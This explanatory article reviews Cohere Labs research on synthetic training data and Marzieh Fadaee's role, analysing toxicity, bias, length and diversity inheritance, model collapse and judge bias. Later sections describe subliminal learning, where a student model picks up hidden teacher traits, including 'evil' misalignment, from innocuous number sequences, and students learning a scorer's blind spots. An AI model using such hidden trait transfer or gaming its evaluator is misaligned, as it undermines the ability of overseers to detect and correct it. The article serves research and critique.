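# Marzieh Fadaee, synthetic data steering and multilingual arbitrage

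## What problem does this work address, and what was Fadaee's part in it?

Marzieh Fadaee is a computer scientist who studies how training data shapes language models, the programs behind chatbots and machine translation. She heads Cohere Labs, the non-profit research lab of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds such models. In 2024 the lab, then named Cohere For AI, released two papers on synthetic data, which is training text written by a model instead of a person. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers can give a model a chosen property, such as low toxicity, by selecting which synthetic answers it trains on. In *Multilingual Arbitrage*, Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2024) asked whether a multilingual model improves when its training text comes from several models, with each prompt sent to the one that answers it best. Fadaee co-authored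 *LLM See, LLM Do* but not *Multilingual Arbitrage*.

### From a teacher's answer to a training example

Developers typically make synthetic data by collecting prompts and having an existing model (the teacher) answer them. They then train another model (the student) on the answers. The student has usually already learned from a huge body of text. Training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples is called fine-tuning.

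Take the question "Which nation placed its astronauts on the moon first?", which Shimabucoro and colleagues print among their examples. Suppose the teacher answers that the United States did, in July 1969, and adds a sentence about Neil Armstrong. The question and the answer together make one training example. During fine-tuning the student computes, at each point in the answer, a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, which is a word or a piece of one). Where the teacher wrote "United", the student may have given that word a probability of 0.3. The training algorithm then shifts the student's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the probability goes up a little. It does the same for the rest of the answer and for the other examples, of which there were about 52,000 in the paper's first experiments. In symbols, the algorithm looks for

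$$\arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat{y})\sim\hat{D}}\big[\log p_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the teacher's answer, $\hat{D}$ the synthetic dataset and $\theta$ the student's parameters. Nothing in the formula depends on whether $\hat{y}$ is true, polite or well phrased. The answer stands in for an ideal one that nobody has written, and the training rewards its facts, its length and its verbal habits alike. Changes that come about in the student this way, without anyone having selected for them, are what the paper terms passive inheritance.

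### Goals without a gradient

Developers often care about properties that the formula leaves out, such as toxicity and variety of vocabulary. Both papers measure variety with MTLD (Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity), which is roughly the average number of words a text goes before repetition pushes the share of distinct words below a fixed level.

Gradient-based training can't optimize such a score directly. For each parameter, the algorithm calculates how much a tiny change would raise or lower the objective. This works for the log-probability in the formula above because it varies smoothly with the parameters. A toxicity score, however, comes from an outside tool that takes finished text as its input. If one parameter changes very slightly, with any randomness in the sampling held fixed, the student will almost always produce the same sentence with the same score. A larger change can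 replace a word and make the score jump. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it can't be used to decide how to adjust the parameters. Such a score is called a non-differentiable objective. MTLD is another, since it depends on counting words.

The usual way round is reinforcement learning. The model generates an answer, the tool scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. This works because of an identity that moves the gradient off the score $f$:

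$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta}}[f(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta}}\big[f(x,y)\,\nabla_{\theta}\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Computing the right-hand side requires only the value of the score and the gradient of the log-probability, and both are available. However, most such methods generate new answers throughout training, and the resulting estimates are noisy. When the goal is general quality, developers usually also need a reward model, which is trained to score how good an answer is, and a frozen reference copy of the student, which is used to stop the student from drifting towards answers that score well without being good.

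Shimabucoro and colleagues use these drawbacks to argue for a simpler method, active inheritance, which means generating several answers per prompt and fine-tuning on the one that scores best on the chosen property. Their argument from cost is sound, but their argument from instability is weaker. They partly concede this, noting that instability is much less pronounced in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They support that point by citing *Back to Basics*, a 2024 paper that Fadaee lists among her own in *publications*.

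### The trouble with a single teacher

Whichever method developers use, they have to choose a teacher model. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) say in *Polyglot Teachers* that this choice is often ad hoc, with the largest available model as the default even where it may be weak in languages other than English. Odumakinde and colleagues give two reasons to worry about this habit.

One risk is that the model copies its teacher's flaws. If the teacher writes clumsy Ukrainian, every Ukrainian example is clumsy, and the dataset contains nothing to correct it. The other is model collapse, the degradation that sets in when each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones. The standard reference is Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Suppose a word appears in one of every 10,000 sentences of human text, and a model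 that has learned this frequency exactly generates 10,000 sentences. There is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the word. If that happens, the next model trains on text without the word and gives it almost no probability, so the word has probably vanished for good from the text it generates, and common phrases take up its share.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data of round $t$ as a mixture,

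$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t}$$

with $\mathcal{D}_0$ the distribution of human text, $p_{\theta_t}$ that of the current model's output and $\lambda_t$ the synthetic share. If $\lambda_t$ is 1 in every round, the loop in the end settles on a single outcome. Cautious generation settings, which favour the most probable words, speed up the loss because they cut off the rare ones first.

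Researchers still disagree about how much real data it takes to prevent this, partly because they define collapse differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) lists conflicting definitions, from early collapse, in which only rare content disappears, to late collapse, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that under standard statistical assumptions a chain of models can avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data, even as the real share shrinks towards zero. It also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises results from other researchers who hold that accumulation only delays collapse.

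Collapse comes from repeated rounds of training on model output, but the students in both Cohere papers were trained on only one round of teacher output. Odumakinde and colleagues link collapse to over-reliance on one teacher, but the number of teachers and the number of rounds are separate variables, and their experiments vary only the teachers. The results are evidence about whether a mixed set of teachers makes a better student, but they don't show whether it would prevent collapse.

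### How to tell whether a student got better

Toxicity and vocabulary are measured separately, but overall quality is commonly measured by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. If two models answer 200 prompts and the judge prefers the new one on 110, the old one on 70 and neither on 20, the new model's win rate is 55 per cent. The judge is now often a language model. Odumakinde and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and a separate Cohere reward model to choose training answers, because using one model for both roles introduces known biases. Using different models reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since both can still favour the same things, such as long answers.

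A random baseline is also necessary: a student trained the same way, but with answers or teachers picked at random. Fine-tuning on almost any teacher's answers changes a student, so comparing the student before and after training overstates the effect of the selection method. The difference between the student trained with selection and the random baseline shows how much selection added. Fadaee's earlier papers show how large this correction can be.

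### Fadaee's earlier work on chosen training data

Fadaee took her doctorate at the University of Amsterdam, where she worked on machine translation and on words that appear too rarely in training data for translation systems to learn. In *Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Fadaee, Bisazza and Monz (2017) created new training sentences containing such words. In a sentence like "My sister drives a car", their program replaced "car" with a rare word that was plausible there according to two language models, such as "motorbike", and changed the German translation to match. With a tenth of the usual English–German training data, this raised translation quality by up to 2.9 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with a human reference translation.

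As a control, the authors also repeated the selected sentences unchanged. This alone produced more than half of the gain on all six test sets, so the new contexts helped, but less than the repetition did.

A year later, Fadaee and Monz (2018) studied back-translation in *Back-Translation Sampling by Targeting Difficult Words in Neural Machine Translation*. In this technique, a reverse model translates real English sentences into German, and the pairs help train a German-to-English system. The German input is synthetic, but the system still learns to produce human-written English, whereas the student in the 2024 papers learns to produce synthetic text. Instead of picking English sentences at random, Fadaee and Monz favoured those containing words the system predicted poorly. On the 2017 German-to-English test, real data alone gave 28.1 BLEU, random back-translation 30.8 and targeted selection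 32.1, so adding synthetic data without targeting accounted for about two thirds of the total gain.

They also found that too much synthetic data made the system worse. With four synthetic pairs for each real one, the score on the same test was 31.1. With ten, it dropped to 23.9, well below the score of the system trained without synthetic data. This happened in a single round of training, so it is a different failure from collapse over generations, but both suggest limiting the proportion of synthetic data.

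Fadaee defended her thesis, *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021), which includes a chapter on data for rare words, in November 2020. By then she was at Zeta Alpha, a Dutch start-up that builds search tools for research literature, where her work used a large language model to generate training data. *InPars* (Bonifacio, Abonizio and colleagues, 2022), to which Fadaee and her three co-authors contributed equally, gave GPT-3 three worked examples and had it write one search question for each of 100,000 documents. The team kept the 10,000 questions to which GPT-3 had assigned the highest average log-probability per token, and trained a search-ranking model on them. On a collection of COVID-19 research papers, the larger version of this model scored 0.78 out of 1 for the quality of its top ten results, compared with 0.69 for ordinary keyword matching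 and 0.67 for the smaller version.

*InPars* resembles active inheritance in that both generate more data than needed, score it, and train on the best. *InPars* drops whole documents whose questions score badly, while active inheritance keeps every prompt and chooses among its answers. *InPars-v2* (2023), by Vitor Jeronymo, Fadaee and five others, replaced the generator's own probabilities with scores from a separate ranking model, which does much the same job as a reward model.

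### Who wrote the two papers

Fadaee joined Cohere For AI in January 2023 as a senior research scientist under its head, Sara Hooker. *LLM See, LLM Do* lists her fourth of five authors, after Luísa Shimabucoro, Sebastian Ruder and Julia Kreutzer and before Hooker. Shimabucoro, Fadaee and Hooker are the corresponding authors, which indicates responsibility for the paper but not who did what. The paper came out in July 2024 with the subtitle "Guiding Data Generation to Target Non-Differentiable Objectives". It was presented that November at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, with the subtitle "Leveraging Active Inheritance to Target Non-Differentiable Objectives".

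*Multilingual Arbitrage*, by Ayomide Odumakinde, Daniel D'souza, Pat Verga, Beyza Ermis and Hooker, followed in August 2024. It appeared at the ACL conference in July 2025 as *Multilingual Arbitration*, with the same idea but a different headline result, so a figure quoted from "the paper" may belong to only one version.

Fadaee's links to that work are indirect and don't make her an originator of arbitrage. She belonged to the same lab. *Multilingual Arbitrage* cites *LLM See, LLM Do* for the claim that a teacher model passes on its weaknesses along with its strengths, and for the bias of model judges. She also co-authored the December 2024 report on Aya Expanse, a family of multilingual Cohere models, which lists data arbitrage among its methods.

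### Her present post and what she has said herself

Fadaee (2025) announced on 5 September 2025 that she would become head of the lab. BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* reported that she succeeded Hooker. She still held the post when World Summit AI published an interview with her, *Multilingual AI's Longitude Problem* (2026), on 3 September 2026.

That interview contains her clearest remarks on synthetic data in her own name. Asked how a small team should build for an underserved language, she warned against relying on synthetic data uncritically. She said a recipe that worked six months ago "might not work right now". The interviewer paraphrased her as saying that teams that never revisit how they generate such data, or how they train reward models on it, often notice the damage late. She was more positive about machine-translated data, calling it "a really good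 starting point" for many languages, though one that a team will eventually want to move beyond.

*The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025), which lists Fadaee last of six authors, is more critical of translation. The group argues that translated prompts carry English framing into other languages and that developers should improve the prompts themselves. In the published interview, Fadaee mentions neither active inheritance nor arbitrage.

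## What does a model pick up from the model that wrote its training data?

The first half of *LLM See, LLM Do* is about passive inheritance, the changes in a student model that nobody selected for. Shimabucoro and colleagues trained students on teacher models' unselected answers to ordinary prompts, then compared each student with its teacher and with the same model before this training. Every student trained on a different model's answers scored higher on toxicity and wrote longer answers than both.

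### Six pairings of teacher and student

The prompts came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general questions and instructions not designed to draw out toxicity, bias or any other trait. LLaMa2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, each answered all of them. The team used each set of answers to train three students: LLaMa2-7B, LLaMa2-13B and Mixtral. In two of the six pairings, the teacher and student were the same model, a setup researchers call self-distillation.

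Each student went through its dataset once. To save memory, the team stored the students' weights at 4-bit precision and trained only a small add-on, using a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns a correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $\alpha$ scales the correction, and the rank $r$, which the team set to 64, limits how complicated the correction can be. They compared every student with the 4-bit version of the untrained model, so that the loss of precision wouldn't count as an effect of the data.

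They profiled the models with more than 26 measures of text style, social bias, toxicity and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). The main toxicity measure is expected maximum toxicity, or EMT. The team took 300 highly toxic prompts from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts, sampled 25 answers to each, and scored every answer with Perspective API, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. With $t(y_{ij})$ as the score of the $j$-th answer to prompt $i$,

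$$\mathrm{EMT} = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\;\max_{1\le j\le 25} t(y_{ij})$$

which the paper multiplies by 100. Only the worst of the 25 answers counts, so the measure is sensitive to rare failures. If one answer in 50 is severely toxic, about 40 per cent of prompts will produce at least one such answer in 25 tries. At one in 20, the figure is 72 per cent.

For MTLD, the measure of vocabulary, the fixed level is usually 0.72. Each time the share of distinct words falls to that level, the program counts one segment and starts over. The score is the number of words divided by the number of segments, averaged over a forward and a backward pass. A 330-word text that splits into six segments scores 55.

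### Students that overshot their teachers

The paper's appendix contains the following results, with the untrained student's value before each arrow.

| Student | Teacher | EMT | Tokens per answer | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | itself | 71.7 → 64.4 | 197 → 191 | 56.4 → 63.5 |
| LLaMa2-7B | Mixtral | 71.7 → 77.2 | 197 → 330 | 56.4 → 55.8 |
| LLaMa2-13B | LLaMa2-7B | 64.2 → 79.7 | 199 → 257 | 55.2 → 62.4 |
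| LLaMa2-13B | Mixtral | 64.2 → 80.5 | 199 → 285 | 55.2 → 58.7 |
| Mixtral | LLaMa2-7B | 65.2 → 86.5 | 148 → 346 | 55.5 → 56.2 |
| Mixtral | itself | 65.2 → 71.1 | 148 → 134 | 55.5 → 64.4 |

Mixtral changed most. Its toxicity started at 65.2 and its teacher's was 71.7, but it finished at 86.5. Its answers grew from 148 tokens to 346, although the teacher averages 197. LLaMa2-7B's answers became 68 per cent longer after training on text from Mixtral, which writes shorter answers than LLaMa2-7B does. (The paper's main text puts this increase at over 100 per cent, which its own table contradicts.)

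The length of the training answers can't fully explain this. The teacher averages come from a separate set of test prompts, and the teachers may have written longer answers for Alpaca. But the outcome also depended heavily on which model was trained, since students trained on the same LLaMa2-7B dataset averaged 191, 257 and 346 tokens, with toxicity scores of 64.4, 79.7 and 86.5.

Shimabucoro and colleagues report that self-distilled models changed less than the others. That holds for length but not for vocabulary, which changed most in Mixtral trained on its own text.

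Training on a teacher model's text increased social bias in some cases and reduced it in others. In BBQ, one of the paper's three bias tests, a model reads about people from different groups and answers questions that the text gives no basis for answering. A score of 0 means that stereotypes don't sway the answers. LLaMa2-13B's disability score rose from 7.71 to 13.88 after training on text from a teacher that scored 5.66, while its scores in the other five categories fell. Mixtral's scores fell in all six categories after training on the same text, and its age score dropped from 24.9 to 16.9, below the teacher's 20.3. The paper reports one value per student without error margins, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

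A developer who checked only standard benchmarks would have missed most of this. After LLaMa2-13B was trained on Mixtral's text, its average score on seven reasoning tests rose slightly, from 62.9 to 63.5, while its EMT rose by 16 points.

### Forgetting as an explanation for the toxicity

The authors suggest that the students forgot some of their earlier safety training. They cite a 2023 study that found models more harmful after fine-tuning on helpfulness data such as Alpaca. Forgetting would explain how a student can become more toxic than its teacher, since the toxicity wouldn't come from the teacher, and "inheritance" would then be a poor name for this part of the result. The experiment can't show whether this explanation is right, because it has no control student trained on human-written answers to the same prompts.

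Later work makes the explanation more plausible. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several studies in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. In one, examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), training student models on a teacher's answers was meant to make them safer but made them less safe, and the paper names forgetting as the most significant cause.

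In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They compared ordinary chat models with versions further trained in step-by-step reasoning. Average toxicity was 17.7 per cent for the chat models and 41.9 per cent for versions fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. Instructing the fine-tuned versions to avoid toxic content lowered their score only to 40.9 per cent.

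However, models that learned from a stronger reasoning teacher reached only 20.3 per cent, and their rate of stereotyped answers rose from 4.9 to 10.5 per cent. In the 2024 experiments, toxicity usually rose while BBQ bias often fell, so neither an increase nor a decrease seems to be a general rule.

Toxicity rose in every case except when LLaMa2-7B was trained on its own output, which made it less toxic. A figure caption in *LLM See, LLM Do* wrongly states that there were no exceptions. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) offers a partial explanation. Training a model on answers in its own phrasing reduces forgetting, because the data stays close to what the model would write anyway. This is consistent with both LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral being less toxic after training on their own text than on the other's. But reduced forgetting should have kept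 LLaMa2-7B's toxicity near 71.7, so it doesn't explain the drop to 64.4.

### Students as judges, and judges of students

Language models often serve as judges, so Shimabucoro and colleagues also checked whether synthetic data changes a model's verdicts. LLaMa2-7B, Mixtral and the four students made from them answered 805 prompts. The team then had the models pick the better answer in every pair of answers to the same prompt. To compare the models with people, the team used 650 instructions with four human judgements each.

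After a model was trained on another model's text, the two models' judgments agreed more. Agreement increased most, by 13.2 per cent, between Mixtral and the LLaMa2-7B student trained on its answers. Agreement with humans depended on the quality of the teacher. It rose from 51.9 to 56.5 per cent for LLaMa2-7B after training on Mixtral's answers, but fell from 67.3 to 57.4 per cent for Mixtral after training on LLaMa2-7B's.

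Mixtral also picked answers from LLaMa2-based models more often, 43.8 per cent of the time compared with 39.4 per cent before. The authors see a possible preference for the teacher's whole family of models. But half the candidate models were LLaMa2-based, so a judge choosing at random would pick them about 50 per cent of the time. Part of the shift may therefore be due to Mixtral becoming a worse judge.

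The student's own base model still mattered more than the data. The authors think replacing a model's original preferences with another's would probably take more data and longer training.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse case, whether a judge favours students trained on its own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

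Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60 per cent against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40 per cent. The midpoint is 50, so GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above it. The preference leakage score is the average of this 20 per cent and the equivalent figure for Gemini's rating of its own student. With Qwen-2.5-14B as the student, the score was 27.9 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 21.9 for LLaMA and Gemini, and 1.7 for GPT-4o and LLaMA. Because the score compares two judges, it can't detect a preference that both share.

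Much of the bias came from surface features. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, and to 9.8 per cent when formatting habits were removed instead. The judges were little better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82.4 per cent of the time.

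The bias also survived a second round of training, in which a new student learned from an earlier student's answers. The score was still about 20 per cent. These results confirm that a teacher's style persists in its students' writing, but they don't test whether a student adopts its teacher's preferences when it acts as a judge.

### Traits that travel through unrelated text

Style and formatting are visible in a training set. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can also acquire a teacher model's trait from text with no visible connection to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenters instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a student on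 the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises research on how this works. Most of the signal is in the few positions in the sequences where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. If the training skips these positions, most of the effect disappears. Other work found that the instruction to love cats acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector.

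In the original experiments, subliminal learning required the teacher and student to share a base model, which limits what it can explain about the 2024 results. Only the self-distilled pairs in those results shared a base, and their teachers had no extra trait to pass on. The largest changes in toxicity and length occurred when the teacher and student were different models.

Newer studies relax this condition. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can transfer between different models when the prompts cover many subjects, as Alpaca's do. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary practice in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained Llama-3.1-8B teachers on survey answers that favoured one demographic group over another, such as Democrats over Republicans. Smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo students then learned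 from these teachers on tasks without explicit opinion questions, and still acquired the teachers' leanings. Because the trait demonstrably came from the teacher, this is passive inheritance in the literal sense.

A student may also acquire a neighbouring trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how much the student's probability of naming each of the 30 rose. A teacher whose favourite was emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3 per cent of 900 tests, some other answer rose more than the teacher's own. Chance alone would produce that result in about 97 per cent of tests, so the teacher's trait still had a clear advantage. These results are only loosely comparable to those for the 2024 students, because these teachers and students shared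 a base model and the measure doesn't show whether a student overshot its teacher.

A teacher's traits can also become easier to detect in a student as the amount of training data grows. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired each student with a control whose teacher had no special trait. The teacher's favourite animal stood out above all alternatives for 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, and for 14 with 40,000. They also trained students on off-topic output from a teacher that had been given an "evil" instruction. According to model judges, these students gave unsafe answers to 10.7 per cent of test prompts after 10,000 examples and 33.7 per cent after 40,000, compared with 2.0 per cent for the control. A small trial run could therefore miss a problem that appears at full scale.

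A student model can pick up a teacher's preference from scores alone, without training on text the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge told to love a certain animal scored a student's lists of numbers or invented words, and the student acquired that preference.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the student is trained and prompted, which is the main reason for caution about these findings. In their experiments it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, around 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also weakened without the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) used in training. A student trained at rank 32 on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with that prompt and 12.9 per cent without it, compared with 8.9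 per cent for the untrained model.

Shimabucoro and colleagues used rank-64 adapters throughout, so their results don't show what full fine-tuning would have done. But their findings are less likely to depend on the choice of rank, because their student models learned from complete answers with visible patterns of style and length, a much stronger signal than a preference for wolves in a list of numbers.

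## Can choosing which outputs to train on make a model less toxic or more varied?

Passive inheritance leaves a student model's new traits to chance. In the second half of *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro and colleagues tried to control those traits through active inheritance, keeping the same training procedure but choosing which answers to train on. This selection sharply lowered toxicity scores and made vocabulary somewhat more varied. It had little effect on length, even though the largest gain highlighted in the paper is in length.

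### One answer kept out of several

For each prompt, the developers score $k$ candidate answers with a function $f$, which can be any measure that a program can compute from the text. The student trains only on the candidate with the highest score, or the lowest for something unwanted such as toxicity. In symbols, a candidate $y$ from the pool $\mathcal{Y}$ enters the training set with probability

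$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x,y)=\max_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}} f(x,y')\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the prompt is the first half of an angry forum post, and four completions have toxicity scores of 0.62, 0.31, 0.08 and 0.45. The student trains only on the one that scored 0.08. The random baseline picks each completion with probability $1/k$, here a quarter, so a student trained this way gets text with an expected score of 0.365.

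Selection can't give an output better than the best one in the pool. If the four toxicity scores were 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.60, the best choice, at 0.55, would still be toxic. Larger pools help, but with diminishing returns. If scores were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest of $k$ would average $1/(k+1)$, which is about 0.17 for five candidates, 0.09 for ten and 0.04 for 25.

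The team built two kinds of pool. The multi-source pool held one answer each from LLaMa2-7B, Mixtral, Google's Gemma-7B, and Cohere's Aya-8B and Command-R+. (Cohere's terms normally forbid training other models on Command-R+ output, so the team needed special permission.) The single-source pool held ten answers from LLaMa2-7B alone, which saves running five models. The team generated these with beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial answers at each step. Such answers often differ by only a few words, so ten of them may offer less choice than five from different models.

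Compared with reinforcement learning, the method needs no reward model and no frozen reference copy of the student. It doesn't need the teacher's probabilities either, so it works with closed models that return only text. However, it generates ten candidates for each of 52,000 prompts, or 520,000 answers, and discards nine tenths of them. When $f$ is a toxicity score, the method still depends on a scoring model that someone else has trained.

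### What selection adds to random picking

The paper's headline figures are increases of up to 116 per cent in length and 43 per cent in lexical diversity, and a decrease of up to 40 per cent in toxicity. All three are changes relative to the same student model before training, not to the random baseline that the paper also reports.

| Property | Student | Candidates from | Before | Random | Selected |
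|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | LLaMa2-7B | LLaMa2-7B | 197 | 184 | 211 |
| Length (tokens) | Mixtral | LLaMa2-7B | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| Length (tokens) | LLaMa2-7B | five models | 197 | 344 | 326 |
| Length (tokens) | Mixtral | five models | 148 | 303 | 321 |
| Vocabulary (MTLD) | LLaMa2-7B | LLaMa2-7B | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Vocabulary (MTLD) | Mixtral | LLaMa2-7B | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
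| Vocabulary (MTLD) | LLaMa2-7B | five models | 56.4 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Vocabulary (MTLD) | Mixtral | five models | 55.5 | 55.9 | 64.2 |
| Toxicity (EMT) | LLaMa2-7B | LLaMa2-7B | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Toxicity (EMT) | Mixtral | LLaMa2-7B | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |
| Toxicity (EMT) | LLaMa2-7B | five models | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Toxicity (EMT) | Mixtral | five models | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

The 116 per cent increase comes from Mixtral, whose answers grew from 148 tokens to 321 after training on the longest answers from the five-model pool. Random picks from the same pool already gave 303, so most of the added length came simply from training on these teachers' answers, and selection accounts for only 18 of the 173 extra tokens. LLaMa2-7B wrote longer answers after training on random picks than on the longest ones, which the authors acknowledge. With Command-R+ as the only source, selection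 again left LLaMa2-7B's answers five tokens shorter than random picking did. These averages come from 100 test prompts and have no error margins, so differences this small may be noise.

The evidence for vocabulary is better. The 43 per cent increase is again Mixtral's, this time with LLaMa2-7B as the source. Random picking produced about half of that increase, but selection beat random picking in all four comparisons, by 7 to 12 points. The gain was similar with Command-R+ as the source, at 11.5 points, although that model is about 15 times the size of LLaMa2-7B. A small source model may therefore be enough for vocabulary.

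The team also trained LLaMa2-7B on five-model pools of 5, 10 and 25 candidates. Larger pools increased the gain in vocabulary but not the gain in length. This makes the two kinds of pool in the table hard to compare, because the single-source pool had twice as many candidates.

How a teacher's text is generated may matter as much as which answers are selected. Mixtral scored 56.2 for vocabulary after training on one unselected LLaMa2-7B answer per prompt, but 67.7 after training on answers picked at random from ten. That difference is about as large as the one between random and selected answers. Beam search is a possible cause, though the paper doesn't discuss it.

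A higher MTLD score doesn't always mean better writing. In the paper's example, an answer about the first nation to put astronauts on the moon, the score rises from 27.6 to 56.2. The new answer gives the same facts but adds an "Additional Information" section naming the launch site, so some of the added variety comes from detail that nobody asked for.

### The toxicity experiment

For toxicity, the team took its prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The training set contained about 11,000 risky prompts, which Perspective API had scored at 0.5 or higher, and 40,000 neutral ones, included to protect the students' general abilities. The five models completed every prompt, Perspective API scored the completions, and the student trained on the least toxic completion for each prompt. The team repeated this with completions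 from a single model. They tested the students on 300 other prompts with scores of at least 0.8, again using expected maximum toxicity (EMT).

Nearly all of the drop in toxicity came from selecting which outputs to train on. With the five-model pool, selection lowered LLaMa2-7B's toxicity score from 71.7 to 42.7, the 40 per cent reduction in the headline, while random picking left it at 70.5. For Mixtral, comparing the student before and after training understates the effect of selection, because random picks raised its score from 65.2 to 72.6. Selection lowered it to 42.5, 30 points below the result with random picks.

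Using several teachers also helped. LLaMa2-7B's toxicity ended 8 points lower with the five-model pool than with ten answers of its own, even though the pool offered half as many candidates. But the training and test prompts came from the same collection of sentence openings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students also became less toxic in ordinary conversation.

### Refusals and other side effects

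One of the paper's two examples of reduced toxicity is a refusal. Before training, the model continued the start of a political rant with more insults and scored 0.43 for toxicity. After training, it answered, "I cannot provide responses that contain profanity or insults", and scored 0.11. In the other example, the model turned a violent confession into a statement about needing help, which is a more useful change.

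A refusal scores low whatever the prompt, so choosing the lowest-scoring candidate favours refusals. The paper doesn't report a refusal rate, and its seven general benchmarks can't measure it because they test reasoning and common sense with multiple-choice questions.

Mixtral's average on those benchmarks fell from 70.2 to between 66.1 and 68.7, depending on the property and the pool. The paper calls this no considerable change, but Mixtral's score on the harder of two sets of school science questions fell from 62.7 to between 50.6 and 58.3. LLaMa2-7B's average stayed within a point of its starting value.

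Mixtral's decline may be due to learning from weaker models rather than to selection. Its average also dropped to 65.6 after training on unselected answers from LLaMa2-7B, a much weaker model. The paper gives no benchmark results for the random baseline, so readers can't separate the two effects.

Shimabucoro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Steering a model toward one property may change others, and they didn't monitor this. The method also can't select training answers by some measures. The BBQ bias score, for example, requires a model's answers to a special set of questions, so nobody can compute it for an arbitrary training answer.

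### Perspective API as judge of its own selection

The most serious problem is that Perspective API was used both to choose the training completions and to score the students. A student that has learned the tool's mistakes gets a good score, because the scoring contains the same mistakes. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticised this kind of circularity in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool.

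Selection can also amplify errors that would otherwise average out. Suppose four completions all deserve a toxicity score of 0.40, but the tool gives them 0.55, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.25. Picking the lowest appears to reduce toxicity by 0.15, but the chosen text is no less toxic than the rest. If the tool's errors follow a pattern, training on thousands of such picks teaches the student model to write the kind of text that the tool scores too low.

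Perspective API's errors follow patterns. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it regularly misses implicit hate speech, which readers recognise only with background knowledge. It scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so an answer that turns abusive later can still get a low score. It overestimates the toxicity of text in African-American English, and in its developers' early tests it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Selecting for low scores could therefore favour veiled hostility over blunt language and remove harmless answers because of their dialect or subject. Shimabucoro and colleagues didn't check for either effect, and they report no human ratings of the student models' toxicity.

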